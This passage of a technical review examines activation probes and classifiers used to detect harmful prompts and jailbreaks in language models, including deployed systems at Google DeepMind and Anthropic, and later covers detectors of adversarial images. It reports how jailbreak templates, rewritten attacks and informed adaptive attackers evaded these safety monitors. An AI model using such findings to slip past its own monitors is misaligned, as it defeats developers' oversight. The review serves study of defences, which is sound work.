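Finally, Wang and colleagues asked three of the models directly whether each prompt was harmful. The models were between 96.5% and 100% accurate on Alpaca, Dolly, AdvBench and HarmBench, so they could recognise most of the HarmBench requests that the probes had missed. But the added question makes the model do further computation, so the answer may not have been in the hidden state that a probe uses. Wang and colleagues also don't report how the models classified the cleaned prompts, which would have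 been a harder test.

### Harmless prompts with alarming words

Wang and colleagues report that their probes had false positive rates of 40% to 80% on the harmless prompts in XSTest, which they attribute to trigger words such as "kill". Such a rate would make a filter unusable for anyone who often asks about killing computer processes. They don't break the range down by model or training set.

Trigger words may not be the whole explanation, because most XSTest prompts are questions, and a probe that had learned to flag questions would also do badly on them. Measuring the false positive rate on ordinary questions without alarming words would help separate the two effects. Wang and colleagues had suitable prompts in the two collections of factual questions they used as benign training data in other experiments.

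### What broader training data can repair

Other probes have caught nearly all of HarmBench without being trained on it. In *Before the Last Token*, Doda (2026) tested probes from SafeSwitch, a system that uses a probe to decide whether to activate a second component, which refuses the request. Doda used the published probe for Llama and trained similar probes for two other models on the same prompts. The probes caught 96% to 100% of HarmBench and over 99% of AdvBench, so poor transfer to new datasets is not inherent to probes.

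Doda then placed harmful requests from another benchmark, SorryBench, inside jailbreak templates.

| Model | Harmless XSTest prompts flagged | Plain harmful prompts caught | Same requests caught in jailbreak templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 23.0% | 95.0% | 72.2% |
| Mistral-7B | 32.5% | 94.6% | 86.9% |
| OLMo3-7B | 36.0% | 95.0% | 63.6% |

The false positive rates on XSTest are below Wang and colleagues' range but still high, and lowering the threshold to catch more jailbreaks would raise them. These probes first reduce the hidden state to 64 numbers. Increasing this to 1,024 changed the jailbreak catch rate by less than six points on Llama and Mistral and lowered it by eight points on OLMo3.

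Part of the problem is that the probes use only the last token. In the missed jailbreaks where Doda could locate the original request, the same probe always gave a high score at the tokens of that request, but the score had fallen by the last token. However, every harmless XSTest prompt also had at least one token with a high score, so flagging prompts by their highest token score caught every jailbreak but also flagged all of XSTest.

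Modelling the whole sequence of hidden states worked much better. Doda fitted one statistical model to the token sequences of plain harmful prompts and another to those of benign prompts, then flagged a prompt if the first model assigned its sequence a sufficiently higher probability than the second did. The method caught 97% to 98% of the jailbreaks and flagged 6% to 15% of XSTest, even though the training data contained no jailbreaks. Here, changing how the detector used the hidden states helped without broader training data. Doda did not test the method against an adaptive attacker.

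A large mixture of datasets shows more clearly how well probes rank new prompts. Fomin's probes still ranked prompts from left-out datasets fairly well. A follow-up, *Prompted to Discriminate* (David and Fomin, 2026), used 13 benchmarks and again left out one at a time. With HarmBench left out, the AUROC for Llama-3.1-8B was 0.81.

David and Fomin raised this to 0.91 by following the prompt with an instruction to classify it as malicious or benign, and taking the hidden state at the end of the instruction. The gain on Llama averaged 3.8 points over nine datasets. Asking for the labels "A" or "B", without explaining what they meant, gave nearly the same gain, 3.6 points, so the benefit apparently comes from asking for a classification at all. On Qwen, where the probe already did very well, the instruction made little difference.

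Even a probe that ranks new prompts fairly well can have the wrong threshold. When Tsatsos trained probes on all of XSTest and tested them on another benchmark, their AUROC ranged from 0.67 to 0.84, compared with 0.64 for the text-only classifier. A threshold that caught 90% of the unsafe XSTest prompts caught only 19% to 34% of the toxic prompts in the new set. At the default threshold of zero, the same probes caught 59% to 81%, but also flagged 29% to 42% of the harmless prompts that sounded harmful.

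The stricter threshold may have been unrealistic, since it apparently came from scores on the training prompts. A probe with thousands of weights can place 450 training prompts far from its boundary, and new prompts will usually lie closer to it, so it is hard to say how much of the drop is due to the change of dataset.

Broader training data can therefore remove the correlation between harm and format, and can teach a probe that "kill" often appears in harmless requests. It can't supply facts that are missing from the prompt, such as whether the user is authorised. It also doesn't set the right threshold for traffic with a different mix of harmless prompts.

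### A probe with an AUROC of 0.933

Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, tested two linear probes, one on a middle layer and one on an early layer, among seven safeguards for Vicuna-7B. They set each threshold to block 1% of a general collection of instructions, then tested the probes on the harmful and benign prompts of JailbreakBench.

| Measure | Middle layer | Early layer |
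|---|---|---|
| AUROC, harmful against benign prompts | 0.933 | 0.643 |
| AUROC, one harmless collection against another | 0.792 | 0.866 |
| Plain harmful prompts blocked | 89 of 100 | 21 of 100 |
| Adaptively attacked prompts blocked | 0 of 300 | 0 of 300 |
| General instructions blocked | 1.8% | 1.3% |
| JailbreakBench benign prompts blocked | 26% | 7% |

The middle-layer probe separated plain harmful prompts from benign ones well, but its threshold did not transfer to JailbreakBench's benign prompts. If one prompt in a thousand were a plain harmful request, about 5% of the probe's flags would be correct when the benign traffic resembled the general instructions, but only about 0.3% when it resembled JailbreakBench's benign prompts.

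A probe that responded only to harm would give an AUROC near 0.5 when comparing the two harmless collections. The early-layer probe separated them better than it separated harmful prompts from benign ones, and Alotaibi and Ahmed conclude that it is largely a topic detector. The middle-layer probe's AUROC was also well above 0.5, so its score depends partly on something other than harm. Alotaibi and Ahmed don't describe the prompts used to train the probes, so it is hard to tell where this dependence came from.

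Neither probe stopped any attack designed with knowledge of it. On the middle-layer probe, attacked prompts scored an average of 66.4 points lower than their plain versions. The highest-scoring attacked prompt reached −10.5, below the threshold of −5.2. The attack succeeded 74% of the time without any safeguard and 73% with this probe. The probe's AUROC of 0.933 on plain requests therefore did not predict its performance against an informed attacker.

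On Llama-2-7B, the middle-layer probe blocked 48 of 100 attacked prompts, meaning the attacker found no prompt that passed the probe for those 48 requests. Against the unprotected model, the attack had succeeded on only one of the 48. A block rate can look high because the detector blocks attempts that would have failed anyway.

### How the choice of benign prompts changes the result

Because AUROC is an average over pairs of harmful and benign prompts, a change in the benign set can alter it even if every harmful prompt keeps the same score. Nikolenko, Papucci and colleagues (2026), in *What Intermediate Layers Know*, give an extreme example. Their detector is not a linear probe. At a middle layer, it uses the model's output matrix to turn each token's hidden state into a probability p(v) for every possible next token v. It then computes the entropy

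H = −[the sum of p(v) · log p(v) over all tokens v]

which is high when the model is uncertain about what comes next. The detector's score is the share of steps along the prompt at which the entropy moves in the direction typical of harmful prompts for that model. This direction is down for Llama and Qwen and up for Gemma.

Nikolenko and colleagues compared harmful requests from AdvBench, HarmBench and StrongREJECT with benign prompts from two general collections, UltraChat and WildJailbreak. They then replaced the benign prompts with those from JailbreakBench. The table gives the mean AUROC over the harmful datasets.

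| Model | General benign prompts | JailbreakBench benign prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.941 | 0.348 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.941 | 0.347 |
| Gemma-7B | 0.759 | 0.436 |

The harmful datasets were the same in both columns, and most of their prompts are plain requests, not jailbreaks. Nikolenko and colleagues attribute the fall in AUROC to the similarity between JailbreakBench's benign prompts and harmful ones. But AUROC fell below 0.5 on all three models, and similarity alone would only bring it down to about 0.5. For StrongREJECT on Llama it was 0.090, which means that in about 91% of pairs of one harmful and one harmless prompt, the harmless prompt scored as more harmful.

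One possible explanation is prompt length, which Nikolenko and colleagues list among the influences on entropy, but they did not compare their detector with a baseline that uses only length. Some of the labels are also debatable, though too few to account for a reversal in 91% of the pairs. For example, one of JailbreakBench's benign prompts asks for an email that gets a user to enter their login credentials.

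Alotaibi and Ahmed's middle-layer probe handled these benign prompts well. It reached its AUROC of 0.933 on the same set, though with a different model and JailbreakBench's own harmful prompts.

Mixing different kinds of benign prompts can hide this sort of failure, because the AUROC on a mixed set is the average of the AUROCs for each kind, weighted by that kind's share of the benign prompts. If 90% of the benign prompts came from the general collections and 10% from JailbreakBench, the entropy detector's overall AUROC on Llama would still be about 0.9 × 0.941 + 0.1 × 0.348 = 0.88, even though the detector does worse than chance on the benign JailbreakBench prompts.

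## Probes in deployed systems

Two large developers use probes in their chatbots, although narrowly trained probes often fail on new data. They trained theirs on more varied examples and paired them with a second detector. The main advantage of a probe is that it adds very little computation, whereas checking every conversation with a second language model of similar ability to the chatbot could double the computation needed.

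Google DeepMind and Anthropic both published their results in January 2026. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes Google DeepMind's work on prompts that ask for help with cyberattacks. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's defence of its Claude models against requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

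### From short prompts to long ones

Kramár and colleagues trained their probes on hidden states from a middle layer of Gemini 2.5 Flash. The training set was small but varied, with 1,928 short attack prompts, 1,206 short harmless ones and 41 conversations that turn malicious over several messages. Students and defenders often ask the same cybersecurity questions as attackers, which makes it hard for a detector to tell them apart. The test data therefore included harmless security questions, such as how a well-known data breach happened.

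Gemini accepts prompts of about a million tokens. The short attacks had fewer than 10,000 tokens, while the long harmless test prompts averaged more than 900,000, nearly all of them from code added around a single request. Probes can be trained on prompts this long, but the prompts' hidden states don't fit in the training hardware's memory, and the training cost 22 times as much as training on short prompts. Kramár and colleagues therefore looked for probes that could learn from short prompts and still work on long ones.

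### Averages and maxima

These probes score every token in the prompt and combine the scores. The simplest version takes the average:

S = (1/n) · [the sum of w · xⱼ for j from 1 to n]

where xⱼ is the hidden state of token j and n is the number of tokens. Suppose that each token in a harmful passage of 50 tokens scores 6, every other token scores −1, and the detector flags any prompt with a combined score above 0. The third prompt below is harmless, but one stray token in it also scores 6.

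| Invented prompt | Average | Maximum | Highest ten-token average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 tokens, including the harmful passage | 2.5 | 6 | 6 |
| 10,000 tokens, including the harmful passage | −0.97 | 6 | 6 |
| 10,000 harmless tokens, one with a stray high score | −1.00 | 6 | −0.3 |

Averaging the probe's scores over the whole prompt detects the short attack but misses the same passage in the long prompt, because 9,950 harmless tokens outweigh it. Taking the maximum score detects both attacks but also flags the harmless prompt. Averaging over each run of ten tokens and taking the highest average classifies all three prompts correctly.

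Using the maximum token score also raises more false alarms as prompts get longer. If every harmless token independently has a one in ten million chance of exceeding the threshold, the probability of a false alarm on n tokens is 1 − (1 − 10⁻⁷)ⁿ. This is 0.01% for 1,000 tokens and 8.6% for 900,000. Real token scores aren't independent, but a longer prompt still has more tokens that could exceed the threshold.

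Kramár and colleagues compared the plain average with several other designs:

- The moving-average probe keeps a running average of the linear scores, with half the weight on the newest token, and uses the highest value that this average reaches.
- The attention probe takes a weighted average over the whole prompt and learns which tokens should get the most weight.
- MultiMax learns several ways of scoring a token, takes the maximum of each over the prompt, and adds these maxima together.
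- The rolling attention probe computes an attention-weighted average in every window of ten tokens and uses the highest.
- AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites programs and builds on the best ones, generated about 2,500 further designs. The two that Kramár and colleagues selected also took maxima over tokens.

Attention can still dilute a harmful passage in a long prompt. If each of the passage's 50 tokens had 150 times the weight of an ordinary token, the passage would have 89% of the total weight in a prompt of 1,000 tokens but 0.8% in one of 900,000.

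Only the plain average and the moving average use linear token scores. The other designs first pass each hidden state through a small neural network, so their decision boundaries can be curved. Their results are therefore evidence that hidden states contain useful information about attacks, but not that a hyperplane separates attacks from harmless prompts.

### Results under distribution shift

The next table gives error rates on data that differ from the training set. "Rewritten attacks" are harmful requests that another Gemini model rewrote to make them harder to detect. The last row gives the error rates of Gemini 2.5 Flash itself when asked to classify the prompt.

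| Detector | Long harmless prompts flagged | Long attacks missed | Multi-turn attacks missed | Known jailbreaks missed | Rewritten attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, average | 0.5% | 99.1% | 63.3% | 70.5% | 47.6% |
| Linear, moving average | 13.6% | 1.7% | 5.4% | 3.0% | 14.2% |
| Attention | 0.0% | 87.9% | 35.9% | 2.4% | 43.4% |
| Attention, also trained on long prompts | 1.2% | 1.3% | 29.3% | 3.3% | 35.5% |
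| MultiMax | 7.8% | 0.4% | 30.5% | 5.2% | 44.8% |
| Rolling attention | 1.2% | 3.0% | 26.3% | 2.4% | 42.5% |
| AlphaEvolve, final design | 1.7% | 4.8% | 32.1% | 11.3% | 27.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.7% | 6.1% | 13.5% | 8.7% | 20.7% |

The plain average missed nearly every long attack. The moving average missed few attacks of any kind, but it flagged 13.6% of long harmless prompts and 75% of harmless multi-turn conversations about security. Rolling attention, which Kramár and colleagues selected for further experiments, did well on long prompts although it wasn't trained on any. AlphaEvolve's design also did well on them, but the search that produced it had used some long prompts to compare candidates, so its test was less independent.

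Better ways of combining scores largely solved the problem of length, but not the problem of new content. Rolling attention still missed about a quarter of the multi-turn attacks and more than 40% of the rewritten attacks. Kramár and colleagues acknowledge that their methods don't significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks.

The comparison may be unfair to linear probes. In a separate test on public datasets, Kramár and colleagues' linear probe had a median AUROC of 0.81, while logistic regression from earlier work reached about 0.95. They attribute the gap to training settings that they had tuned for larger probes. Better settings might also have improved the linear results on cyberattacks, but a plain average would still dilute the signal from a short passage.

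Kramár and colleagues also combine all the error rates into one weighted figure to rank the detectors. They state weights of 50 for false alarms on ordinary traffic, 5 for missed attacks and 2 for false alarms on harmless security questions, but the published totals fit a weight of 2 for missed attacks. Those totals are 2.64% for rolling attention, 2.04% for Flash and 6.18% for the plain average. With the stated weights, they would be about 4.2%, 3.1% and 12.3%. The paper says that one version of rolling attention outperformed all the language models, but Flash has the lowest error in the main table under either weighting. The probe's advantage is that it costs less than a ten-thousandth as much to run as Flash.

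### How the errors of two stages combine

On short prompts, the rolling attention probe caught 91% of attacks and flagged 0.7% of ordinary harmless prompts. If one prompt in a thousand were an attack, only about 12% of the prompts it flagged would be attacks. A second, more accurate detector can check the flagged prompts before the system refuses any of them.

Suppose the first stage catches 95% of attacks and flags 5% of harmless prompts. The second stage, when tested on all prompts, catches 90% of attacks and flags 1% of harmless prompts. The system refuses a prompt only if both stages flag it. Out of a million prompts that include 1,000 attacks, the first stage flags 950 attacks and 49,950 harmless prompts and sends them to the second stage. If the second stage has the same error rates on these prompts as on all prompts, it flags 855 attacks and about 500 harmless prompts. The combined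 true positive rate is then 0.95 × 0.90 = 85.5%, and the combined false positive rate is 0.05 × 0.01 = 0.05%. The share of flagged prompts that are attacks rises from 1.9% after the first stage to 63% after the second.

This multiplication is valid only if the two stages make their errors independently. The general rule, applied separately to attacks and to harmless prompts, is

P(both flag) = P(first flags) × P(second flags, given that the first did)

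The second stage's rate on the prompts it receives may differ from its rate on all prompts. A harmless question about poisons could easily trigger both detectors, for example. The individual error rates alone leave a range of possible results:

| How the errors overlap | Attacks caught | Harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Never on the same prompt | 85% | 0% |
| Independently | 85.5% | 0.05% |
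| As much as possible | 90% | 1% |

When the two stages' errors overlap as much as possible, the false positive rate is 20 times the product of their separate rates. Overlapping errors help with attacks, since fewer different attacks get through, but the system can catch at most the 95% that the first stage passes on, because the second stage never receives the other 5%.

A probe can therefore be useful as a first stage even if attacks and harmless prompts are not linearly separable in the hidden states it reads. In the example, the first stage flags almost 50,000 harmless prompts, and the second stage clears nearly all of them. The first stage mainly needs to miss few attacks, so developers can set its threshold low, as long as they have the capacity to check every prompt that scores above it.

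Kramár and colleagues use a different arrangement, in which prompts with low probe scores pass, those with high scores are flagged, and only those in between go to Flash. Flash therefore can't correct a false alarm on a high-scoring prompt. This system had a lower weighted error than Flash alone at about one-fiftieth of the cost, though the uncertainty is large. The paper gives the share of prompts sent to Flash as 8% in one place and about 3% in another.

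### Constitutional Classifiers++

Anthropic's earlier system, described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), used one classifier for prompts and another for replies. Anthropic trained both on synthetic examples generated from a "constitution", a set of written rules about which content to allow. According to Anthropic's *Next generation constitutional classifiers*, the system added 23.7% to compute costs and raised refusals of harmless queries by 0.38%.

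Cunningham and colleagues first replaced the pair with a single exchange classifier, which takes the prompt and reply together as input. To reduce the compute required, they then added a smaller language model as a first stage, and later replaced that model with a linear probe.

In the final system, the probe scores every exchange while Claude is writing its reply. If the score exceeds a threshold, the exchange goes to a classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small language model. The final score is

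z = 0.55 · z_probe + 0.45 · z_classifier

The final decision uses the probe's score again, so the errors of the two stages are linked by design and their separate rates can't simply be multiplied. Suppose the system refuses when z is above 0. If the classifier score is −2, the system would allow an exchange with a probe score of 1 (z = −0.35) but refuse one with a probe score of 3 (z = 0.75).

Cunningham and colleagues combined the probe's scores with the classifier's because the two seemed to pick up different signals. On about 7,000 exchanges from earlier red-teaming, in which people try to break a system's defences, the probe's scores correlated less with the Haiku-based classifier's than a smaller language model's scores did. The combination let through fewer attacks than either detector alone. The probe alone almost matched the Haiku-based classifier, though it flagged more harmless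 scientific requests.

The probe's training method also had to suit long exchanges. Each training exchange has one label, but a harmful exchange may begin with many harmless tokens. Cunningham and colleagues average the probe's scores over 16 tokens at a time and weight the loss at each position t by

exp(z̄ₜ) / [the sum of exp(z̄ᵢ) over all positions i]

where z̄ₜ is the averaged score at that position. With averaged scores of −4, −4 and 3, the last position gets 99.8% of the weight. The probe can therefore treat a harmless opening as harmless without much penalty, even if the exchange as a whole has a harmful label. In a harmless exchange, the same weighting penalises an isolated high score heavily. At run time, the system uses a moving average instead of the 16-token window.

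### Compute cost and refusals on real traffic

The table compares the final system with its predecessors. Compute is relative to Anthropic's reimplementation of the older design, which used separate classifiers for prompts and replies.

| System | Relative compute | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and reply classifiers | 100 | 0.073% |
| One exchange classifier | 150 | 0.038% |
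| Smaller language model, then classifier | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier | 3.5 | 0.050% |

Anthropic estimates that the final system would add about 1% to the compute used for Claude Opus 4.0 traffic. The paper reports a 40-fold reduction in compute compared with the single exchange classifier, but part of that came from newer models and more efficient software. The step that introduced the probe reduced compute about eightfold.

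This saving is close to what can be calculated from the paper's other figures. In the system with two language models, the first stage used about 77% of the compute, and replacing it with a probe removes nearly all of that. The share of traffic sent to the second stage also fell, from about 10% to 5.5%. Multiplying 27.8 by 0.23 and 0.55 gives 3.5, the relative compute used by the final system.

Cunningham and colleagues ran the system in shadow mode on Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic from December 1, 2025 to January 1, 2026. Shadow mode normally means that a system scores real traffic without acting on the results. The system would have refused 0.05% of queries. The probe escalated 5.5%, which is 110 times as many, so the second stage cleared more than 99% of the escalated queries.

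Anthropic's summary describes the 0.05% as refusals of harmless queries, but the paper defines it as the share of all queries refused, which may include some real attacks. The summary also reports an 87% drop from the original 0.38%. The drop is about a third when compared with the 0.073% for the new implementation of the older design, and the two intermediate systems had even lower refusal rates. Differences in traffic and in the models being guarded may have affected all these comparisons.

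### Red-teaming results

Anthropic gave participants API access to the guarded model and offered up to $35,000 for getting past its defences. The goal was a universal jailbreak, a single strategy that works on all eight target questions. An answer counted if it scored at least half as well as an unguarded model's answer on a checklist of details. Anthropic recorded a high-risk vulnerability when one strategy succeeded on more than five questions.

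Red-teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system and made about 198,000 attempts. They found no universal jailbreak and one high-risk vulnerability, which took 30 hours to discover. This is a rate of 0.005 vulnerabilities per thousand attempts. For the separate prompt and reply classifiers, red-teamers found 13 vulnerabilities in 695,000 attempts, or 0.019 per thousand.

These counts are too small to establish that the final system is more robust. If both systems had the same underlying rate, there would still be about a 15% chance of finding at most one of the 14 vulnerabilities in the final system. The guarded models, the rewards and half of the target questions also changed between the two tests. A bounty programme can also miss weaknesses. Experts working outside the programme found universal jailbreaks for the system with two language-model stages, although participants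 had found none.

Anthropic argues that probes are harder to fool because an attacker can't easily manipulate a model's internal representations. The red-teaming results are consistent with this for attackers with only API access, though the red-teaming tested the whole system and not the probe alone. The results don't show that the probe would withstand an attacker who could read its scores or the model's weights. Informed attackers defeated Alotaibi and Ahmed's probes on Vicuna-7B.

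### Later systems in 2026

Anthropic has since used probes against cyber misuse as well. *Section 3*, an unofficial summary of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, describes probes that monitor three categories of use. NeuralTrust, a security company, reports that a probe screens all traffic to Claude Opus 5 and sends flagged conversations to a language-model classifier.

OpenAI also added activation classifiers for cyber abuse with GPT-5.6, alongside refusal training, other classifiers and offline detection, according to its *Path to Astra* (September 2026). *Path to Astra* gives no error rates for the activation classifiers. The jailbreak tests in the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cover the main model without its production safeguards, so their scores don't measure how much the activation classifiers contribute.

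## Density, local dimension and nearest neighbours in image classifiers

In 2017 and 2018, researchers proposed several detectors that compare a new image with a classifier's training images. Under the manifold hypothesis, an attack should push an image off the surface where the training data lie, because it changes pixels in ways that natural images don't vary. One detector uses kernel density, another uses local intrinsic dimensionality, and a third uses nearest neighbours at every layer of the classifier. All three did well on the attacks of the time, but other researchers later defeated each one with attacks designed to evade it.

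### Kernel density in the last hidden layer

Feinman, Curtin and colleagues (2017), in *Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts*, measured how closely training images surround a new image. Their representation φ(x) is the vector of activations in the classifier's last hidden layer. If the network assigns image x to class t, the kernel density of x is

K(x) = (1/n) · [the sum of exp(−‖φ(x) − φ(xᵢ)‖² / σ²) over the n training images xᵢ of class t]

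A training image adds almost 1 to the sum if it is very close to x and almost 0 if it is far away. The detector flags x if K(x) is low. The bandwidth σ determines what counts as close, as these invented distances show:

| Distances to three training images | K(x) with σ = 1 | K(x) with σ = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 1, 2 | 0.388 | 0.983 |
| 2, 2.5, 3 | 0.007 | 0.938 |

With σ = 1, the first image has 57 times the density of the second, but with σ = 10 their densities are almost equal. A very small σ is also a problem, because the score then depends almost entirely on the nearest training image.

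The sum covers only the class the network predicts. If an attack makes the network classify a "4" as a "9", the detector checks whether the image lies among the training images of "9". Feinman and colleagues expected an attack to move an image just far enough to change the prediction, without reaching the region where real nines lie. When they followed a few digits through an attack, the density for the original class fell and the density for the wrong class rose. The two usually crossed near the point where the prediction changed.

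Kernel density can't detect an adversarial image that lands close to the wrong class's training images. Feinman and colleagues therefore added a second score. They ran each image through the network 50 times, using dropout to switch off a random set of units each time, and measured how much the predictions varied.

They tested both scores on handwritten digits (MNIST), house numbers (SVHN) and small photographs (CIFAR-10). The next table gives the share of adversarial images whose density was lower, or whose uncertainty was higher, than the original image's. FGSM takes one gradient step, BIM takes many small ones, and JSMA changes a limited number of pixels. CW, Carlini and Wagner's attack, searches for a small change that still causes the error.

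| Attack | MNIST: lower density | CIFAR-10: lower density | CIFAR-10: higher uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 95.6% | 70.1% | 74.7% |
| BIM, stopped at the first error | 98.0% | 76.4% | 83.4% |
| BIM, continued well past it | 90.5% | 98.8% | 4.0% |
| JSMA | 98.5% | 91.5% | 93.5% |
| CW | 98.4% | 92.4% | 92.9% |

When BIM continued well past the first error, the network nearly always became more certain of its wrong answer than it had been of the right one. Density still fell for these images, so the two scores complement each other.

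A detector has no access to the original image, so these percentages are not detection rates. It has to compare the score with a fixed threshold, and some clean images have low density too. Logistic regression on both scores gave an AUROC of 0.926 on MNIST, 0.855 on CIFAR-10 and 0.902 on SVHN. Feinman and colleagues trained it on adversarial images from the same attacks, so these results are little evidence of how well it would detect new ones.

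### Carlini and Wagner's re-test

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) defeated ten detectors, including both of Feinman and colleagues' scores, with attacks designed for each one. Six of the ten were also much less effective than their developers had believed against an attacker who didn't know a detector existed.

On CIFAR-10, kernel density failed even against this uninformed attacker. The adversarial image had a higher density than its original in 80% of cases, whereas Feinman and colleagues had found a lower density in 92.4% of cases for a CW attack on the same dataset. The two experiments used different networks and different versions of the attack. Feinman and colleagues' version altered as few pixels as possible, and its changes had an average length of 2.70, compared with 0.169 on one of Carlini and Wagner's unprotected CIFAR-10 networks. It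 isn't clear which difference mattered most, but low density is evidently not a general property of adversarial images.

Kernel density detected uninformed attacks on MNIST. An informed attacker could still evade it, but the average change to the image rose from 2.05 to 3.81, enough for people to begin to notice. Keeping the reference bank secret didn't help. The attack worked equally well when the attacker had only 5% of the training images and the detector used the other 95%.

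The dropout score was the hardest of the ten detectors to evade. It caught 60% of the adversarial images in Carlini and Wagner's first attack. They traced the failure to the function they were optimising, and with a better one they succeeded 98% of the time. On CIFAR-10, the required change to the image was about five times as large as without the detector, but still imperceptible.

### Local intrinsic dimensionality

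Kernel density depends on how near the neighbours are, while local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) depends on how quickly the number of neighbours grows with distance. *Characterizing Adversarial Subspaces Using Local Intrinsic Dimensionality* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2018) uses LID to describe the regions where adversarial images lie.

On a flat sheet covered evenly with points, doubling the radius of a circle multiplies the number of points inside by four. In a solid block, doubling the radius of a ball multiplies the number by eight. In m dimensions the factor is 2ᵐ, so the growth reveals the dimension. In general, if F(r) is the share of the data within distance r of a point, the LID at that distance is

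LID(r) = r · F′(r) / F(r)

where F′ is the derivative of F. If F(r) is proportional to rᵐ, this equals m. The LID of the point itself is the limit as r shrinks to zero.

A detector has only a limited number of examples, so it estimates LID from the distances r₁ to rₖ between the point and its k nearest neighbours, in increasing order:

LID ≈ −1 / [the mean of log(rᵢ / rₖ) for i from 1 to k]

If the number of points grows as rᵐ, the ratios rᵢ/rₖ raised to the power m are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Their logarithms average −1, so log(rᵢ/rₖ) averages −1/m and the formula returns m.

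Here is the calculation for two sets of four neighbours:

| Distances | log(rᵢ / rₖ) | Mean | Estimated LID |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4 | −1.386, −0.693, −0.288, 0 | −0.592 | 1.7 |
| 3.4, 3.6, 3.8, 4 | −0.163, −0.105, −0.051, 0 | −0.080 | 12.5 |

The furthest neighbour is at distance 4 in both sets. In the second set, all the neighbours are almost equally far away. This is typical of high dimensions, because most of the volume of a high-dimensional ball lies near its surface. The inner 85% of the radius contains 72% of the volume in two dimensions and 14% in twelve.

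Multiplying every distance by ten leaves the LID estimate unchanged, so it contains no information about how near the neighbours are. Ma and colleagues give an example of two points with the same number of neighbours within a fixed distance, the same average distance to them and the same kernel density. The normal point has an estimated LID of 1.53 and the adversarial point 4.36.

### Why adversarial images should have a higher LID

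A clean image on a low-dimensional surface has neighbours on the same surface, so its local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) should be roughly the dimension of that surface. An attack can change every pixel independently, so it is likely to push the image off the surface. Ma and colleagues also expected the neighbours of an adversarial image to come from the surfaces of several classes, which together span more dimensions than any one of them.

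Suppose an image has neighbours at distances 1, 2, 3 and 4 on a flat surface, and an attack moves it a distance h straight off that surface. By Pythagoras, a neighbour at distance d is now at distance √(d² + h²).

| Shift h | New distances | Estimated LID |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 1.7 |
| 0.5 | 1.12, 2.06, 3.04, 4.03 | 1.8 |
| 5 | 5.10, 5.39, 5.83, 6.40 | 8.1 |

The LID estimate rises a lot only if the shift is large compared with the distances between neighbours. An attack usually changes an image's pixels far less than two different photographs differ, so the rise is unlikely to show in the raw image. The rise can grow as the network processes the image. On Ma and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network, LID began to separate adversarial images from the others only in the fully connected layers near the output, and did so best in the last layer.

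### The LID detector and its results

The detector has three steps:

1. Compute the image's activations at every layer of the network.
2. At each layer, find the nearest neighbours among 100 randomly chosen clean training images and estimate the LID.
3. Give the estimates, one per layer, to a logistic regression trained on adversarial, clean and randomly noisy images.

The final decision is a linear rule applied to neighbourhood statistics. The CIFAR-10 classifier had 26 layers, counting steps such as pooling, so each image had 26 features.

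| Attack | AUROC, MNIST | AUROC, CIFAR-10 | AUROC, SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|
| One gradient step | 0.969 | 0.824 | 0.976 |
| BIM, stopped at the first error | 0.996 | 0.825 | 0.876 |
| BIM, continued | 0.998 | 0.998 | 0.997 |
| JSMA | 0.922 | 0.959 | 0.951 |
| CW | 0.992 | 0.989 | 0.976 |

LID did better than the combination of kernel density and dropout uncertainty in all fifteen cases. When Ma and colleagues trained the CIFAR-10 detector only on attacks that take one gradient step, its AUROC was still 0.933 on CW and 0.899 on JSMA. They presented the detector as a proof of concept.

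It is doubtful whether these estimates measure the dimension of a surface. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, Ma and colleagues used 20 neighbours from a random sample of 100 images. With ten classes, the sample contains only about ten images of each, so even a clean image must have many neighbours from other classes. In the last layers, where the network has separated the classes, a clean image might have ten neighbours at distance 1 and ten at distance 10, which gives an estimate of 0.9. An image between two classes might have ten at distance 5 and ten at distance 10, which gives 2.9. The score may therefore partly measure whether an image lies well inside one class. If so, an attack that pushed an image deep into the wrong class would make it look clean.

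The estimates are also noisy. With 20 neighbours, chance alone would typically change an estimate by a fifth or more, even for data that fill the space evenly. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that the estimator is unstable on such small samples and argue that training the logistic regression compensates for this. Using 1,000 images instead of 100 improved detection.

### What happened to LID under re-test

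Ma and colleagues also attacked their own detector by adding an LID term to the attacker's objective. The attack failed on every MNIST image, 95.7% of CIFAR-10 images and 97.2% of SVHN images, even against a version of the detector that used only one layer. They concluded that the added term doesn't make detection harder.

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), however, examined nine defences from ICLR 2018, including the LID method, in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*. Against LID, they reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 5% without changing any pixel by more than 0.031 on a scale from 0 to 1, or 8 of 256 brightness levels.

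Seven of the nine defences, including LID, relied on what Athalye and colleagues call obfuscated gradients. In such a defence, adversarial images still exist, but the gradients don't lead an ordinary attack to them. One of the warning signs they list is that an attack fails even with no limit on the size of the change. Such an attack should succeed, because the attacker could in principle replace the image with a real one from another class. Ma and colleagues' objective penalised large changes but didn't forbid them, so by this criterion, the attack's failure rates of 96% to 100% were a sign that it was too weak.

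An attacker may not even need to know about LID to evade it. In *On the Limitation of Local Intrinsic Dimensionality for Characterizing the Subspaces*, Lu, Chen and Yu (2018) made adversarial images on one network, used them against another, and found LID ineffective at characterising them on both MNIST and CIFAR-10.

### Deep k-Nearest Neighbours

Papernot and McDaniel (2018), in *Deep k-Nearest Neighbors*, looked at the labels of an image's neighbours at every layer. An adversarial "4" still looks like a "4" to a person, so in the first layers most of its neighbours should be fours. If the network classifies it as a "9", the neighbours must change from fours to nines in a later layer. For a clean image, the labels should agree across all layers.

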